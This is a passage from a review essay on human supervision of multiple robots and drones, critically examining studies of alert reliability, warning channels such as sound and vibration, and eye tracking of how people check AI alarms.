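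A simple calculation called the fan-out model estimates how many robots one person can handle. If a robot can run alone for 20 seconds and then needs five seconds of help, the supervisor can help four others in the meantime, making five. But this leaves out the time a robot waits while the supervisor helps another robot or works out what is wrong. Bahodi and colleagues cite work by Cummings and colleagues in which adding such waiting times reduced the number of vehicles one person could handle by 36% to 67%, which would lower the estimate from five robots to two or three. Alerts shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, but if two robots need help at once, one still has to wait.

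People are also not very good at deciding which robot to help. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, had 16 people send two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a building to fetch tokens. They earned a point for each token and lost one for each robot still inside after eight minutes. Scores were highest with four to six robots and fell with eight. People with eight robots could have left two outside, but only three people used fewer than eight.

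The researchers then used a model to find a better order for helping the robots, which they predicted would raise the score with eight robots by almost three points. Twelve new participants used three modes. In the manual mode, they chose the robots themselves. In the guided mode, the interface highlighted the robots that the model recommended. In the automatic mode, participants clicked "Next" and the system picked the robot.

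Neither form of help raised scores significantly, but the test was not very sensitive. Judging by its degrees of freedom, it treated the 36 scores as if they came from 36 different people, although each person had worked in all three modes. Participants spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot in the automatic mode than in the manual mode. Crandall and colleagues think this was partly because participants had to find out what was happening to a robot they hadn't chosen.

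In the guided mode, people's choices agreed with the model about 60% of the time, only a little more than the 50% in the manual mode. Still, eight of the 12 people liked the guided mode best, and several said the highlights drew their attention to robots they might have missed. Eight liked the automatic mode least, even though people rated their workload lower in it.

The extra 1.6 seconds would matter more if many alerts were false. The hypothetical drone assistant from the first section gives 98 false alerts. If a supervisor took 1.6 seconds to get their bearings after each one, their attention would be away from the other three drones for more than two and a half minutes in total, not counting the time spent checking the alerts.

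Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, describe a similar result, in which directing people to robots in a demonstrably better order did not improve performance. They had earlier suggested that people may switch less efficiently when they do not choose the switch themselves. However, Dahiya et al. (2023), in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, interrupted 39 people monitoring several robots, either with a robot fault to correct or with unrelated messages, and found no significant change in their task performance.

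### Alarms that miss half of the failures

*Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared two ways of showing alarms when several robots need help at once. One display showed all current alarms, and the other showed a single alarm at a time, starting with the quickest repair.

Doing the quickest repair first keeps the total waiting time down. Suppose three robots need repairs of 5, 10 and 30 seconds. In that order they wait 0, 5 and 15 seconds, or 20 in total. In the reverse order they wait 70. But the rule doesn't account for urgency, and the robot that needs 30 seconds may be the one about to hit someone. KDDI's tool for driverless vehicles ranks the vehicles by urgency instead. Showing one alarm at a time also makes it harder to tell whether a robot with no visible alarm is healthy or waiting its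 turn.

People performed equally well with both displays. This shows only that directing operators' attention did no obvious harm, though Chien and colleagues take it as confirmation that doing so can improve performance.

The experiment also compared alarms that were 90% and 50% reliable. In *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) tested the same two displays at a high and a low reliability. They explain that the unreliable system failed to detect some of the robots' failures. Its errors were therefore misses, which did not occur in Bahodi and colleagues' experiment.

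In the 2012 experiment, people resolved a larger share of robot failures when the alarms were more reliable. This could happen even if they monitored the robots the same way. Suppose people always resolve 90% of the failures that trigger an alarm and 40% of those that don't. They would resolve 85% of all failures if 90% of them triggered an alarm, but only 65% if half did. To detect a change in how much people rely on the alarms, researchers need to measure how often people resolve failures without an alarm at each level of alarm reliability.

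More frequent alerts also increased workload in the 2012 experiment, whereas warnings reduced it for Bahodi and colleagues' participants. The difference may come from the tasks. Bahodi and colleagues' participants only had to correct stray robots, and the warnings saved them from having to search for those robots. In Chien and colleagues' experiments, people were also looking for targets, so an effective alarm could increase their workload by interrupting them with a repair they would otherwise have overlooked.

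### Alerts about what might happen

The alerts described so far concerned robots already in trouble. In a search-and-rescue mission, robots may be out of contact for long periods, and the supervisor has to use old information to decide where to send them. *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance* (Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested alerts for this situation, combined with suggestions for assigning tasks. Supervisors with alerts made faster and better decisions, and their missions went better.

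In an earlier paper from the same group, *An Alert-Generation Framework for Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams*, Al-Hussaini, Gregory and Gupta explain how such a system can determine when to issue an alert. Supervisors first list the situations they want to know about, such as a robot missing a planned meeting with another robot, and set a probability threshold for each. The system then simulates the rest of the mission many times, using the robots' instructions and last known states. It issues an alert if the estimated probability of a listed situation reaches the threshold.

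Random simulations can miss rare failures. Suppose a breakdown has a 2% chance of happening and would then make a robot miss its meeting 41% of the time. The overall risk of a missed meeting from this breakdown is 0.8%, so 100 random simulations would contain no such case about 44% of the time. The system therefore deliberately simulates selected breakdowns and weights the results by how likely each breakdown is.

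These alerts can be wrong. According to the paper, the estimates may represent the real situation poorly because good models of the random events in a mission are hard to build. The paper also describes a stricter check that can guarantee that some alerts are correct. For example, a robot that could not reach a meeting point in time even at top speed in a straight line will certainly miss the meeting. But such a guarantee only prevents false alarms, and the system still gives no warning of a situation that nobody put on the list.

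Even with perfect estimates, many alerts would look false. In one test, the estimated chance of a missed meeting was as high as 41%, depending on where and when another robot broke down. A supervisor who gets an alert at 41% will see the meeting go ahead 59 times out of 100. An alert may also look false if the supervisor acts on it and prevents the problem. A probability threshold helps by setting a minimum for the positive predictive value. If alerts appear only above 30%, and the estimates are accurate, at least 30% of them will come true unless someone intervenes, however rare the event is. The drawback is that supervisors get no alerts about smaller risks. Among 100 robots that each have a 20% chance of missing a meeting, about 20 will miss it without any alert.

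In the 2024 study, participants who trusted automation more performed better when they had alerts. They may also have performed better without alerts, so this result alone does not show that they gained more from them. Agreeable and conscientious participants benefited the most from the alerts, perhaps because such people follow suggestions more readily. That explanation is only a guess, but if it is right, poor alerts could harm them the most.

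### Limiting what the supervisor can do

An assistant can also limit the supervisor's possible responses to an alert. In *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people each monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Some participants could choose from all six possible responses, while for others a simulated AI had greyed out all but four, two or one.

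In the preprint *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a sound and highlighted icons announced every critical situation ten seconds before the participant had to act. The task was only partly a monitoring task, because participants didn't have to detect anything. The experiment is therefore about what people do after an accurate alert.

In the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy, the correct action was always available. People with only one option decided faster and more accurately than everyone else, since they could only go wrong by not clicking. The overall comparison found no significant difference in accuracy between people with two, four and six options. One reason may be that the AI removed the mistakes people were least likely to make, leaving the wrong options that participants in an earlier study had chosen most often.

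People with one option felt less autonomous than the other groups, and the gap grew over time. By the ninth round, they rated their autonomy about 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale. They also found the work less meaningful. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous made better decisions, but this may be because success made them feel in control. They learned after each round whether they had saved the drone, and one of the two autonomy questions was whether they could decide independently how to prevent crashes.

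Faas and colleagues stress that the gain from restricting choice depends on the AI being right. If the only available action is wrong, a supervisor who recognises the mistake still can't choose the correct one. The tenth round did not test whether people would overrule a mistaken AI, because none of the six actions could save the drone.

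## Visual, auditory and combined warnings in remote supervision

A farmer who supervises a driverless sprayer from the cab of another machine has to watch their own driving and work amid engine noise. *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, a doctoral thesis (Ezeagba, 2025), compared visual, auditory and vibrating fault warnings in four experiments.

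The main experiments in this section varied either the modality of the warnings or whether a signal was continuous. None varied the warnings' reliability or the number of machines.

Ezeagba judges warnings by how well they support situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels in 1995: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. The supervisor of the four drones might perceive that drone 3's battery is at 22%, understand that this is too little for the flight home, and project that the drone will come down in about six minutes. A beep helps only with perceiving, because it signals only that something is wrong.

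### Faults on one sprayer and on three machines

Participants sat in a tractor cab in a laboratory at the University of Manitoba. They used an upper screen to search the internet for answers to farming questions, and a lower screen showed the simulated machines.

In the first experiment, 25 people supervised one sprayer. Each fault triggered a visual alert on the lower screen with either a sound or a vibration on the wrist, and participants pressed a button when they noticed it. They worked once in a quiet cab and once with recorded tractor noise at 78 decibels.

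Participants took about 2.5 seconds to respond in every condition. With vibration they were 34 milliseconds faster in the quiet cab and 36 milliseconds faster in the noisy one. Ezeagba concludes that vibration works better in quiet surroundings and that the two warnings do not differ in noise, but the average advantage was nearly the same in both. The thesis also reports a significant interaction, meaning that the advantage of vibration depended on the noise. Detecting this two-millisecond difference would require measuring it to within about one millisecond, yet response times varied between people by 400 to 600 milliseconds, so some of these figures are probably wrong. Either way, a farmer would not notice a 1.4% difference in response time.

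Preferences were clearer, with about three quarters of participants preferring vibration. Some said the warning sound was hard to tell from the background noise, but six people found the sound less annoying than the vibration.

The last experiment used three machines, two cultivators and a planter, with tractor noise throughout. The participants were 25 new people without farming experience and five farmers. After tapping a status bar to acknowledge a warning, they chose the machine's condition from one list and then the right response, including how urgent it was, from another. These are the averages for the 25 non-farmers:

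| | Visual and sound | Visual and vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the eyes moved to the warning | 1.17 s | 1.45 s |
| Time to acknowledge the warning | 5.30 s | 6.02 s |
| Condition identified correctly | 89.3% | 89.8% |
| Time to choose the condition | 4.61 s | 4.74 s |
| Right response chosen | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| Time to choose the response | 5.68 s | 6.18 s |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Sound helped people notice the warning sooner, but the study found no significant difference in how well they understood it or anticipated what they would need to do. This makes sense, because both versions showed the same coloured message on the screen.

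The choice of channel also made little difference to the total response time. The three response times added up to 15.6 seconds per warning with sound and 16.9 seconds with vibration. Participants spent most of that time reading and choosing, which neither sound nor vibration could shorten much.

Vibration was slightly ahead in the first experiment and clearly behind in the last, possibly because Ezeagba replaced the small wrist motor with a waist belt that vibrated at much lower frequencies. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies in which drivers had to take over from an automated car, found that people often responded faster to vibrations at the hands than in the seat. Where a person feels a vibration may therefore matter as much as the choice between vibration and sound. But the last experiment also had more machines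 and more complicated signals than the first, and these could explain the change instead.

The farmers showed no significant difference in response time between the two warnings. Three of the five farmers preferred vibration, whereas 60% of the non-farmers preferred sound. However, five people are too few to draw conclusions about farmers in general.

### Reading a letter or decoding it

In the two experiments in between, Ezeagba tested each channel by itself, again with one sprayer, and used 25 new people in each experiment. The visual warning was a coloured letter: N for nozzle, B for boom (the arm that carries the nozzles) or T for tank. The sound and vibration warnings gave the same letters in Morse code, with pitch or vibration frequency in place of colour.

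One experiment tested understanding by asking participants which part the warning concerned and whether its condition was normal or abnormal. The other tested projection. Its warnings had three levels of urgency, and participants chose among nine responses, such as stopping immediately to unplug a nozzle or checking it at the next refill.

| | Visual | Sound | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition identified correctly | 96.7% | 86.7% | 76.0% |
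| Right response chosen | 89.3% | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| Time to choose the response | 7.0 s | 10.8 s | 10.6 s |

Ezeagba takes these results as strong evidence for giving priority to visual warnings. However, the visual trials required reading a letter, while the others required decoding one from Morse after a short training session. The experiments did not include a spoken warning such as "nozzle blocked", which might have worked as well as the letter. The results do show how hard it is to convey a detailed message through tones or vibrations. People still did much better than chance, which was one in nine on the harder task, so they were able to learn the code.

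The word "projection" also overstates what was tested. Red meant high urgency, so a participant who saw a red N could pick "stop machine immediately" without predicting what would happen next. The designer had already made that prediction and encoded the result in the colour. This is a sensible way to design a warning, but the question then tests whether people can read the urgency code. Projection in Endsley's sense would mean watching the flow through a nozzle decline and realising that the nozzle will soon be blocked.

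Some of the messages in these experiments correctly reported that a part was normal. They were not false alarms, but they interrupted the internet search just as a fault message would. When critical events are as rare as in the four-drone example, a system that announced normal conditions aloud would be too disruptive.

Ezeagba describes no wrong warnings in any of the four experiments, and no faults that occurred without a warning. A participant could therefore have ignored the machines until a warning came without doing any worse. The results show how quickly and accurately people respond to reliable warnings, but not whether they would check a warning that might be wrong.

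### What each channel can carry

An alert for the four drones has to pick out one of 24 values on the grid. The channels differ in how they can do that, and in what happens when two drones fail together:

| | Identifies the drone and the problem | Remains available | Several alerts at once | Reaches someone looking elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight on the grid | Yes, by its position | Until someone clears it | Yes | Often not |
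| Tone | Only with a learned code | No | Tones may mask each other | Yes |
| Speech | Yes, in words | Only if repeated | One message at a time | Yes |
| Vibration | Only with a learned code | No | Hard to tell apart | Yes, if the person feels it |

A busy supervisor can safely leave a highlight for later, but not a tone or a spoken alert. Someone who is rerouting drone 1 can finish and still find the battery cell of drone 3 lit. With a tone, they would know only that something had happened. With a spoken alert, they would have to remember the message, and if drone 4 failed during a message about drone 3, the new message would have to be delayed or overlap with the first.

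Even two sounds can mask each other. *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Donmez, Graham and Cummings, 2008) describes an experiment from the previous year in which people supervised one to four simulated drones. A continuous sound indicated how far a drone had strayed from its course, and beeps signalled that a drone would reach a target late. People responded to late arrivals most slowly with this combination, and the researchers suspected that the continuous sound had drowned out the beeps. Two highlights on different parts of a screen would not mask each other this way, although a person can look at only one at a time.

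Vibration works in noise and does not disturb anyone else in the control room. In a meta-analysis of 45 studies by Prewett, Elliott and colleagues (2012), adding vibrations to visual cues improved performance. When vibrations replaced visual cues, some of the benefits shrank and others depended on how complex the information was. This fits the Morse code results. Vibration can replace a simple visual signal, such as a flash that means "look now", but it is a poor replacement for a line of text.

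The parts of a combined alert can carry different information. In the last farm experiment, the sounds and vibrations used one set of letters for both cultivators and the letter T for the fuel tank of all three machines. As the thesis describes the code, it did not distinguish cultivator 1 from cultivator 2, so participants must have relied on the on-screen message for that. The sound or vibration only had to make them look. This arrangement is attractive for a fleet because a single tone can serve any number of drones while the screen shows which one needs help.

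### Six alarms during a simulated take-off

Cun, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared single and combined alarms directly in *Optimizing Multimodal Alarm Design for Attention Allocation in Discrete Monitoring Tasks*. Discrete monitoring here means making separate routine checks at set times while staying ready for an alarm. Twenty-two participants monitored a simulated aircraft take-off and reported when the speed or altitude reached certain values. Each run lasted just under three minutes and included one alarm for one of four emergencies, such as an engine failure. Participants had eight seconds to press the right key.

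The alarm was a flashing message, a synthetic voice modelled on Boeing's cockpit alerts, or a combination that could include a vibration on the wrist. It came at one of four levels of workload, depending on what the participant was doing at that moment. Each person met every alarm once at every workload, which makes 88 trials per alarm. The numbers below combine the results for the separate workloads:

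| Alarm | Correct, low workload (of 22) | Correct, other workloads (of 66) | No key pressed in time (of 88) | Dealt with the alarm first (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5 | 62 | 18 | 14 |
| Sound | 21 | 62 | 2 | 20 |
| Visual and sound | 22 | 63 | 2 | 17 |
| Visual and vibration | 22 | 62 | 2 | 18 |
| Sound and vibration | 22 | 65 | 0 | 13 |
| All three | 22 | 63 | 0 | 17 |

Cun and colleagues conclude that the alarm using all three channels worked best overall. It got the fastest responses at low workload and the best ratings from users. Sound with vibration got the most correct responses, but by a margin too small to mean much.

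Participants missed the visual alarm 18 times, and 16 of those misses came at the "low" workload, when they had just finished a routine check. In the other three conditions, they did equally well with the visual alarm and with sound. Cun and colleagues suggest that participants had relaxed after the check and become less vigilant. But participants had even less to do in the baseline condition, and only two of 22 missed the visual alarm there.

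Where participants were looking may be a better explanation. In the baseline condition, the next item on the list was a speed, so they had reason to watch the speed display. In the low-workload condition, they had just reported an altitude, and the next item was another altitude. They may have seen the flashing message more easily while watching one display than the other. This is only a guess, because the paper reports no eye-movement data, but it would fit designers' existing concern that visual alerts work well only for people who happen to be looking nearby. A test can therefore produce an excellent average even if most people miss the alert at a particular moment.

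Another of the paper's claims, that sound guides attention better than sight, is based on the last column of the table. In some runs the alarm came at the same time as a routine voice call-out, "V1", which was the cue for participants to judge the aircraft's speed. They had been told to deal with the alarm first. Of the 22 participants, 20 did so when the alarm was a sound and 14 when it was visual.

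The evidence that sound makes people deal with the alarm first is weaker than it looks. A test of all six alarms together found no significant difference (p = 0.093). Cun and colleagues then compared only the visual alarm with the sound alarm and got p = 0.014, but six alarms make 15 possible pairs, and the usual correction for that many comparisons lowers the significance threshold to about 0.003. The combined alarms do not support the claim either. Sound with vibration had the lowest rate of all, at 13 out of 22. Across the four alarms that included sound, people dealt with the alarm first 76% of the time, compared with 73% for the two that did not.

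Every alarm in this study was real, so participants had no reason to hesitate over whether to believe it. Each run also contained exactly one alarm, so participants who had not yet had one could expect it, as Cun and colleagues acknowledge.

### What a second channel adds

The take-off experiment allows a rough test of redundancy gain. People failed to respond in time to the visual alarm in 20% of trials and to the sound in 2%. If the two failures were independent, people should have missed the combined alarm less than once in 88 trials. They missed it twice, as often as they missed the sound alone, so adding the visual alarm to the sound prevented no misses. Adding sound to the visual alarm prevented nearly all of them. The sound alone left so few misses to prevent that the experiment could not have detected a further gain of any size.

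The benefit of adding a second warning channel depends mostly on how bad the first one was. Ezeagba describes an earlier experiment by Edet and Mann on supervising farm machines, which compared single warnings with combinations. Sound with vibration did best overall, but vibration alone was among the fastest warnings in tractor noise. Ezeagba writes in the thesis abstract that combined warnings improved perception, but none of the thesis's experiments compared a combined warning with a single one, so they cannot show this.

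Reviews of many studies find more consistent gains in speed than in accuracy. In *Comparing the effects of visual-auditory and visual-tactile feedback on user performance*, Burke and colleagues (2006) pooled 43 studies and found that adding sound or vibration to visual feedback made people faster and improved their performance scores, but had little effect on how many errors they made. According to Donmez and colleagues' summary of the review, sound helped most when people had one task and a moderate workload, and vibration helped most when they had several tasks and a high workload. In Ezeagba's last experiment, however, participants responded faster with sound even though they had two tasks and a noisy cab.

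*The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers' Response Time* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that vibration is the most promising single channel and that responses tend to get faster as channels are added. The review of takeover requests also found that drivers generally responded faster to vibration than to visual warnings, especially when they were doing a visual task, and that combined warnings could be faster still. *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles* compared four combined warnings in a driving simulator, and drivers took over soonest with the one that used all three channels.

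Supervisors can be expected to react faster to two channels than to one, because they can respond to whichever signal registers first. Suppose a sound and a vibration each take either one or two seconds to register, independently and with equal probability. Either alone takes 1.5 seconds on average. When they are used together, both are slow only one time in four, so the average falls to 1.25 seconds. The supervisor learns nothing more about the problem from the second signal. This may be why speed improves more reliably than accuracy, which depends on understanding the message.

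Speed is also the measure least suited to unreliable alerts, because response times don't show whether drivers rightly ignore false warnings or brake hard for every one. The drone assistant is again a useful example, with its 18 true alerts and 98 false ones. If a more insistent alert saves 0.7 seconds each time, which was the advantage of sound over vibration in the last farm experiment, the supervisor gains about 13 seconds on the true alerts. If it also interrupts their work for one extra second at each false alert, they lose 98 seconds. The cockpit experiments with tracking tasks gave some reason to expect sound to interrupt work in this way, and a channel that the supervisor cannot ignore at all might interrupt it more.

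Adding another warning channel can also do harm even when every alert is true. In the take-off experiment, 20 of 22 people put the alarm first when they only heard it, but only 13 did when they also felt a vibration on the wrist. Cun and colleagues did not test that difference separately, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the vibration may have signalled urgency without helping people choose between two things that both seemed urgent.

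### A signal that never switches off

Apart from the continuous sound for drones straying off course, the warnings described so far start only when something happens. A signal can also run continuously and change with the machine's state, as engine noise does in a car. Donmez and colleagues tried this at MIT with vibration and pressure. Twelve people, mostly members of the laboratory, supervised four simulated drones on a strike mission while listening to radio chatter for the word "push".

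They wore a wristband with five small motors. In the continuous version, it buzzed throughout the mission. If a drone was three degrees off course, one motor buzzed about every six seconds, and at nine degrees three motors buzzed every two and a half seconds. In the threshold version, the wristband didn't buzz until a drone was ten degrees off course, and then all five motors buzzed once. A vest with air bladders signalled that a drone would reach its target late. In one version, the vest stayed inflated until the person dealt with the problem, and more bladders inflated for more important targets. In the other, it inflated for two seconds.

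People corrected a drone's course about 2.5 seconds sooner with the continuous wristband than with the threshold version. Part of this advantage came from the design, since the continuous wristband buzzed more strongly before the drone was ten degrees off course, while the threshold version gave no information until then. But a continuous signal is meant to give this earlier information, without a set point at which a deviation counts as a problem.

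The false alarms and misses of an ordinary alert depend on the threshold its designer set. A continuous tactile signal has no built-in threshold, so the supervisor chooses one, and can choose a stricter one for a drone near a power line. The signal can still be wrong if the sensor behind it is wrong. It also occupies the supervisor's sense of touch all the time, although most of the time no action is needed.

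People generally disliked the constant buzzing. Most preferred the threshold version of the wristband, and some felt that the continuous one slowed them down, although on average it made them faster. Several suggested a wristband that starts buzzing only after a certain deviation and then buzzes more strongly as the drone strays further. Donmez and colleagues consider this a possible compromise, but it would bring back the threshold and the possibility of false alarms and misses.

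For late arrivals, by contrast, people responded 1.7 seconds sooner when the vest inflated briefly than when it stayed inflated. Donmez and colleagues suggest that a single alert suits events that either happen or don't, while a continuous signal suits gradual changes. The idea is plausible, but the study used a different device for each type of event. The late-arrival result also depends on excluding five very slow responses, of 34 to 42 seconds, four of which were to the brief inflation. Including them would add roughly three seconds to the average for brief inflation and less than one second to the average for continuous inflation, which would cancel or reverse the difference.

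At least one of those slow responses followed an equipment fault. A participant reported that the vest had not inflated for the first late arrival, so the alert system had accidentally missed a critical event. The participant took at least 34 seconds to respond, even though the screen showed throughout that the drone was late.

One such case is weak evidence, especially as the same participant had trouble feeling the vest at all, but it fits what others said after the experiment. Some had come to use the vibrations and pressure as their main way of finding problems, and looked at the screen only after they felt something. Donmez and colleagues saw this as a promising sign of acceptance, but also as a danger if the signals ever failed. Apart from such faults, the signals in the study were accurate, and every condition included them, so the experiment could not show how much less these people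 looked at the screen than they would have without the signals.

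## Eye tracking of supervisors who check, or do not check, AI alarms

An eye tracker records where on a screen a person is looking. It could have measured how often the people in Donmez and colleagues' study waited to feel a signal before they looked at the screen. It can also show whether people read the value an alert refers to or respond without looking.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, recorded people's gaze during a drone-monitoring task in which an AI suggested alarms. They used the recordings to build a model, also called RelEYEance, that estimates how much a person relies on the alarms. How people checked the alarms distinguished appropriate reliance from over-reliance and under-reliance, and also influenced their performance. In a second user study, the model reliably detected over-reliance and under-reliance in real time. Wu and colleagues suggest using it to trigger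 messages that correct people's behaviour as they work.

By appropriate reliance they mean a suitable trade-off between deciding quickly and verifying what the AI suggests. In Meyer's terms, this is mostly compliance.

Of the other experiments in this section, one varied the accuracy of an AI's suggestions and two varied whether a visual cue appeared. None of the three varied the number of vehicles or compared visual with auditory alerts.

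### Why outcomes are not enough

Suppose the assistant reports that drone 3's battery is low, and two supervisors accept the alert. One first reads the battery value, which is 8%, while the other presses the button without looking. The alert is true, so both are right, and a researcher who scores only outcomes will record two cases of appropriate reliance. The supervisors' responses differ only when an alert is false, because the one who checks reads 45% and rejects the alert, while the other accepts it.

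The drone assistant from the first section soon gives a false alert, because 84% of its alerts are false. A more accurate assistant takes much longer to give one. If 95% of alerts are true, there is a 36% chance that 20 alerts in a row will all be true. An evaluation of that length could easily give the same score to a person who checks every alert and a person who checks none.

Outcomes also hide other differences:

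| | After reading the value | Without reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a true alert | Good judgement | Right, but on trust |
| Accepts a false alert | Misreading | Misplaced trust |
| Rejects a true alert | Misreading | Misplaced distrust |
| Rejects a false alert | Good judgement | Right, but out of distrust |

Scoring by outcome merges the two cells in each row. A supervisor who has given up on the drone assistant and dismisses every alert unread would be right about 98 of 116 alerts (84%). That could pass for careful work, but the other 18 alerts were for real events. The cells also call for different remedies. Someone who misreads the battery value needs a clearer display, and a reminder to check would not help.

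### When a look counts as a check

The argument is sound but incomplete without a way to tell from gaze whether a supervisor has checked an alert. Requiring a long look would miss quick checks, because a supervisor can read "rotor off" in a fraction of a second. In a related drone study, *Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights*, Wu and Feit (2025) counted any look of at least 50 milliseconds. That threshold includes quick checks, but it also includes glances that pass over the icon without the supervisor taking in the number.

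A supervisor may also have read the battery value a second before the alert arrived. They would already know the alert is true and have no reason to look again, but a measure that starts at the alert would record that they accepted it without checking. The measure could also record a check that didn't happen, since people can look straight at something and fail to notice it when their mind is on another task.

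A supervisor's gaze is easier to interpret when the alert is separate from the evidence needed to check it. After a spoken alert about drone 3's battery, a supervisor who looks at the battery reading is almost certainly checking the alert. If the alert is a highlight on the reading, the same look may show only that the highlight caught their eye.

Even a perfect record of who checked which alerts would not show who should have checked. If a check takes 1.5 seconds and acting on a false alert wastes ten, checking all 116 of the drone assistant's alerts would take 174 seconds and save 980, assuming that a check always exposes a false alert. If 99% of alerts were true, checking 100 of them would take 150 seconds and save only ten. On these figures, checking saves time overall only if more than 15% of alerts are false. Checking is harder to justify if the delay is itself dangerous, as when a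 drone with a failing rotor has only a few seconds to land.

People do seem to check less when alarms are more often right, as blind compliance rose with the alarm's positive predictive value in the experiments that Schuler pooled. A supervisor who stops checking excellent alerts may have correctly learned that they are reliable, and Wu and colleagues' idea of a trade-off allows for this. But judging an unchecked acceptance to be a mistake requires knowing how often the alerts are right and how serious the consequences of errors are, and eye tracking measures neither.

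The correcting messages would themselves be imperfect alerts. Suppose a supervisor wrongly skips the check on five of every 100 alerts. A gaze model that catches 90% of these lapses and wrongly flags 10% of the other cases would send about 14 messages per 100 alerts, of which only four or five would be justified. A supervisor who is told to check alerts they have just checked properly will soon learn to ignore the messages. This is the base-rate problem described in the first section, and "reliable" detection in a study does not remove it.

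### Looking at the AI or at the evidence

An earlier experiment used gaze differently and got a seemingly opposite result. In *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, Cao and Huang (2022) asked people to work out how a structure of 15 coloured cubes would look from above or below and fill in the answer on a four-by-four grid. Once a participant had filled in four squares, an AI's suggested answer appeared beside the picture. There was no time limit. The analysis covered 35 people and 347 puzzles.

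The larger the share of time that people spent looking at the AI's suggestion, the more closely their answer matched it. The correlation was only 0.19 for both kinds of puzzle, so gaze accounted for less than 4% of the variation in agreement, although Cao and Huang call the correlation strong. Gaze correlated somewhat more strongly with people's ratings of how much they had relied on the AI, at 0.30 for the view from above and 0.37 for the view from below. It had no detectable relation to how much people said they trusted the AI.

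Agreement with the AI is also a doubtful measure of dependence on it here. While practicing without the AI, people got 99% of the squares right when they viewed the structure from above. With an AI that was always correct, their answers would match its suggestions almost perfectly even if they never looked at the suggestions.

One version of the AI was always correct, one got 97.5% of the squares right on average, and one got only 49% right. The match between people's answers and the AI's suggestions fell from 98% to 90% and 55%, so people noticed the poor quality and mostly resisted it. But the share of time they spent looking at the suggestions did not differ reliably between the three versions, so it did not show how closely people followed them.

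The participants' comments make it fairly clear that most of those who mentioned the AI used it to check their own work. Of the 24 people who mentioned it when describing their strategy, 18 said that they solved the puzzle themselves and then compared their answer with the AI's. The gaze data fit this for the easier puzzles, where the suggestion's share of people's gaze rose from 9% in the first half of the time after it appeared to 17% in the second half. For the harder puzzles, the share was 17% throughout. Cao and Huang offer another explanation, which may play a part, that looking at an option makes people like it more and so look at it longer.

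A drone supervisor checks an AI alarm by looking from the alarm to the raw value, such as the battery reading. More time on the AI's message might mean more dependence on the AI, while more time on the battery reading usually means less. A total for "time spent looking at the AI" would mix the two whenever the message and the reading are close together.

A person's response to one suggestion may be easier to recognise than their general dependence on an AI. *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?* (Selim, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) applied machine learning to people's viewing behaviour to model when they disagree with an AI. Disagreement is useful to detect, but a person can disagree with an alarm either because they have read the value or because they never believe alarms.

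### What a highlight takes from the rest of the screen

Wu and Feit (2024) found in *Enhancing Saliency Prediction in Monitoring Tasks* that highlights get people to look at the right place sooner, using a simulation of four delivery drones. Their 2025 paper, which appears to use the same data, describes in more detail how people looked at the rest of the screen.

Participants watched 32 icons, eight for each of four drones, with a value below each icon. Twenty-eight people, most of whom had never flown a drone, completed four five-minute runs. Sixty-four critical events occurred, such as a battery falling below 10% or a rotor switching off, and each lasted 15 seconds. The icon's background turned yellow in 33 of them. Participants pressed the space bar when they noticed an event. They also had to keep track of all the other values, and the simulation paused occasionally for them to answer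 questions about two of these.

| | Highlighted events | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| Critical events detected | 96% | 75% |
| Time to respond | 1.33 s | 5.16 s |
| Looks at the icons that the questions asked about | 1.27 | 2.62 |
| Moves of the eyes between icons, per second | 2.54 | 3.08 |
| Score on the questions | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Within a second of being highlighted, an icon had about half of people's total attention. It would have had 3% if they had spread their attention evenly over the 32 icons. A critical icon that wasn't highlighted reached only about 10% over the first five seconds. By the end of those five seconds, though, a highlighted icon was getting little more attention than one that wasn't highlighted.

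During highlighted events, people looked half as often at the icons covered by the questions and moved their eyes between icons less. But their scores on the questions were almost the same, and the difference was not statistically significant. Wu and Feit take the eye movements as a sign that highlights may narrow attention and reduce overall awareness.

The evidence for a harmful loss of awareness is weak. Without a highlight, people took about five seconds to find a critical event and looked at more icons while searching. The highlight would have made some of this extra looking unnecessary. At most one event occurred in each 15-second interval, so people who had noticed this pattern could reasonably relax once they had found the event.

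The comparison was also uneven, because only five of the 20 pauses for questions fell during highlighted events, while 13 fell during unmarked ones. The timing was the same for all participants, so the two averages cover different moments and probably different icons, some of which may be harder to remember or less interesting to look at. But ten questions per person are too few to rule out a modest drop in awareness.

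The two papers differ on how long people looked at the critical icon. The 2024 paper found no significant difference in the number or duration of looks. In the 2025 analysis, which covered only the events that people detected, they looked at a highlighted icon for 5.4 seconds and an unmarked one for 8.0 seconds. Wu and Feit suggest that people may examine highlighted information less thoroughly. But no highlight in this experiment was false, so people had little to examine and were right to press the space bar at once.

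As an alert system, these highlights had a positive predictive value of 100% and missed 31 of 64 events. People failed to detect about eight of those 31, compared with one or two of the 33 highlighted ones. We can't tell whether reliance on the highlights caused the eight misses, because participants never worked without highlights and might have missed just as many that way. The test also did not include false highlights, which would have drawn half of people's attention to a healthy drone for about a second each time.

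### Cues for changes the supervisor has not looked at

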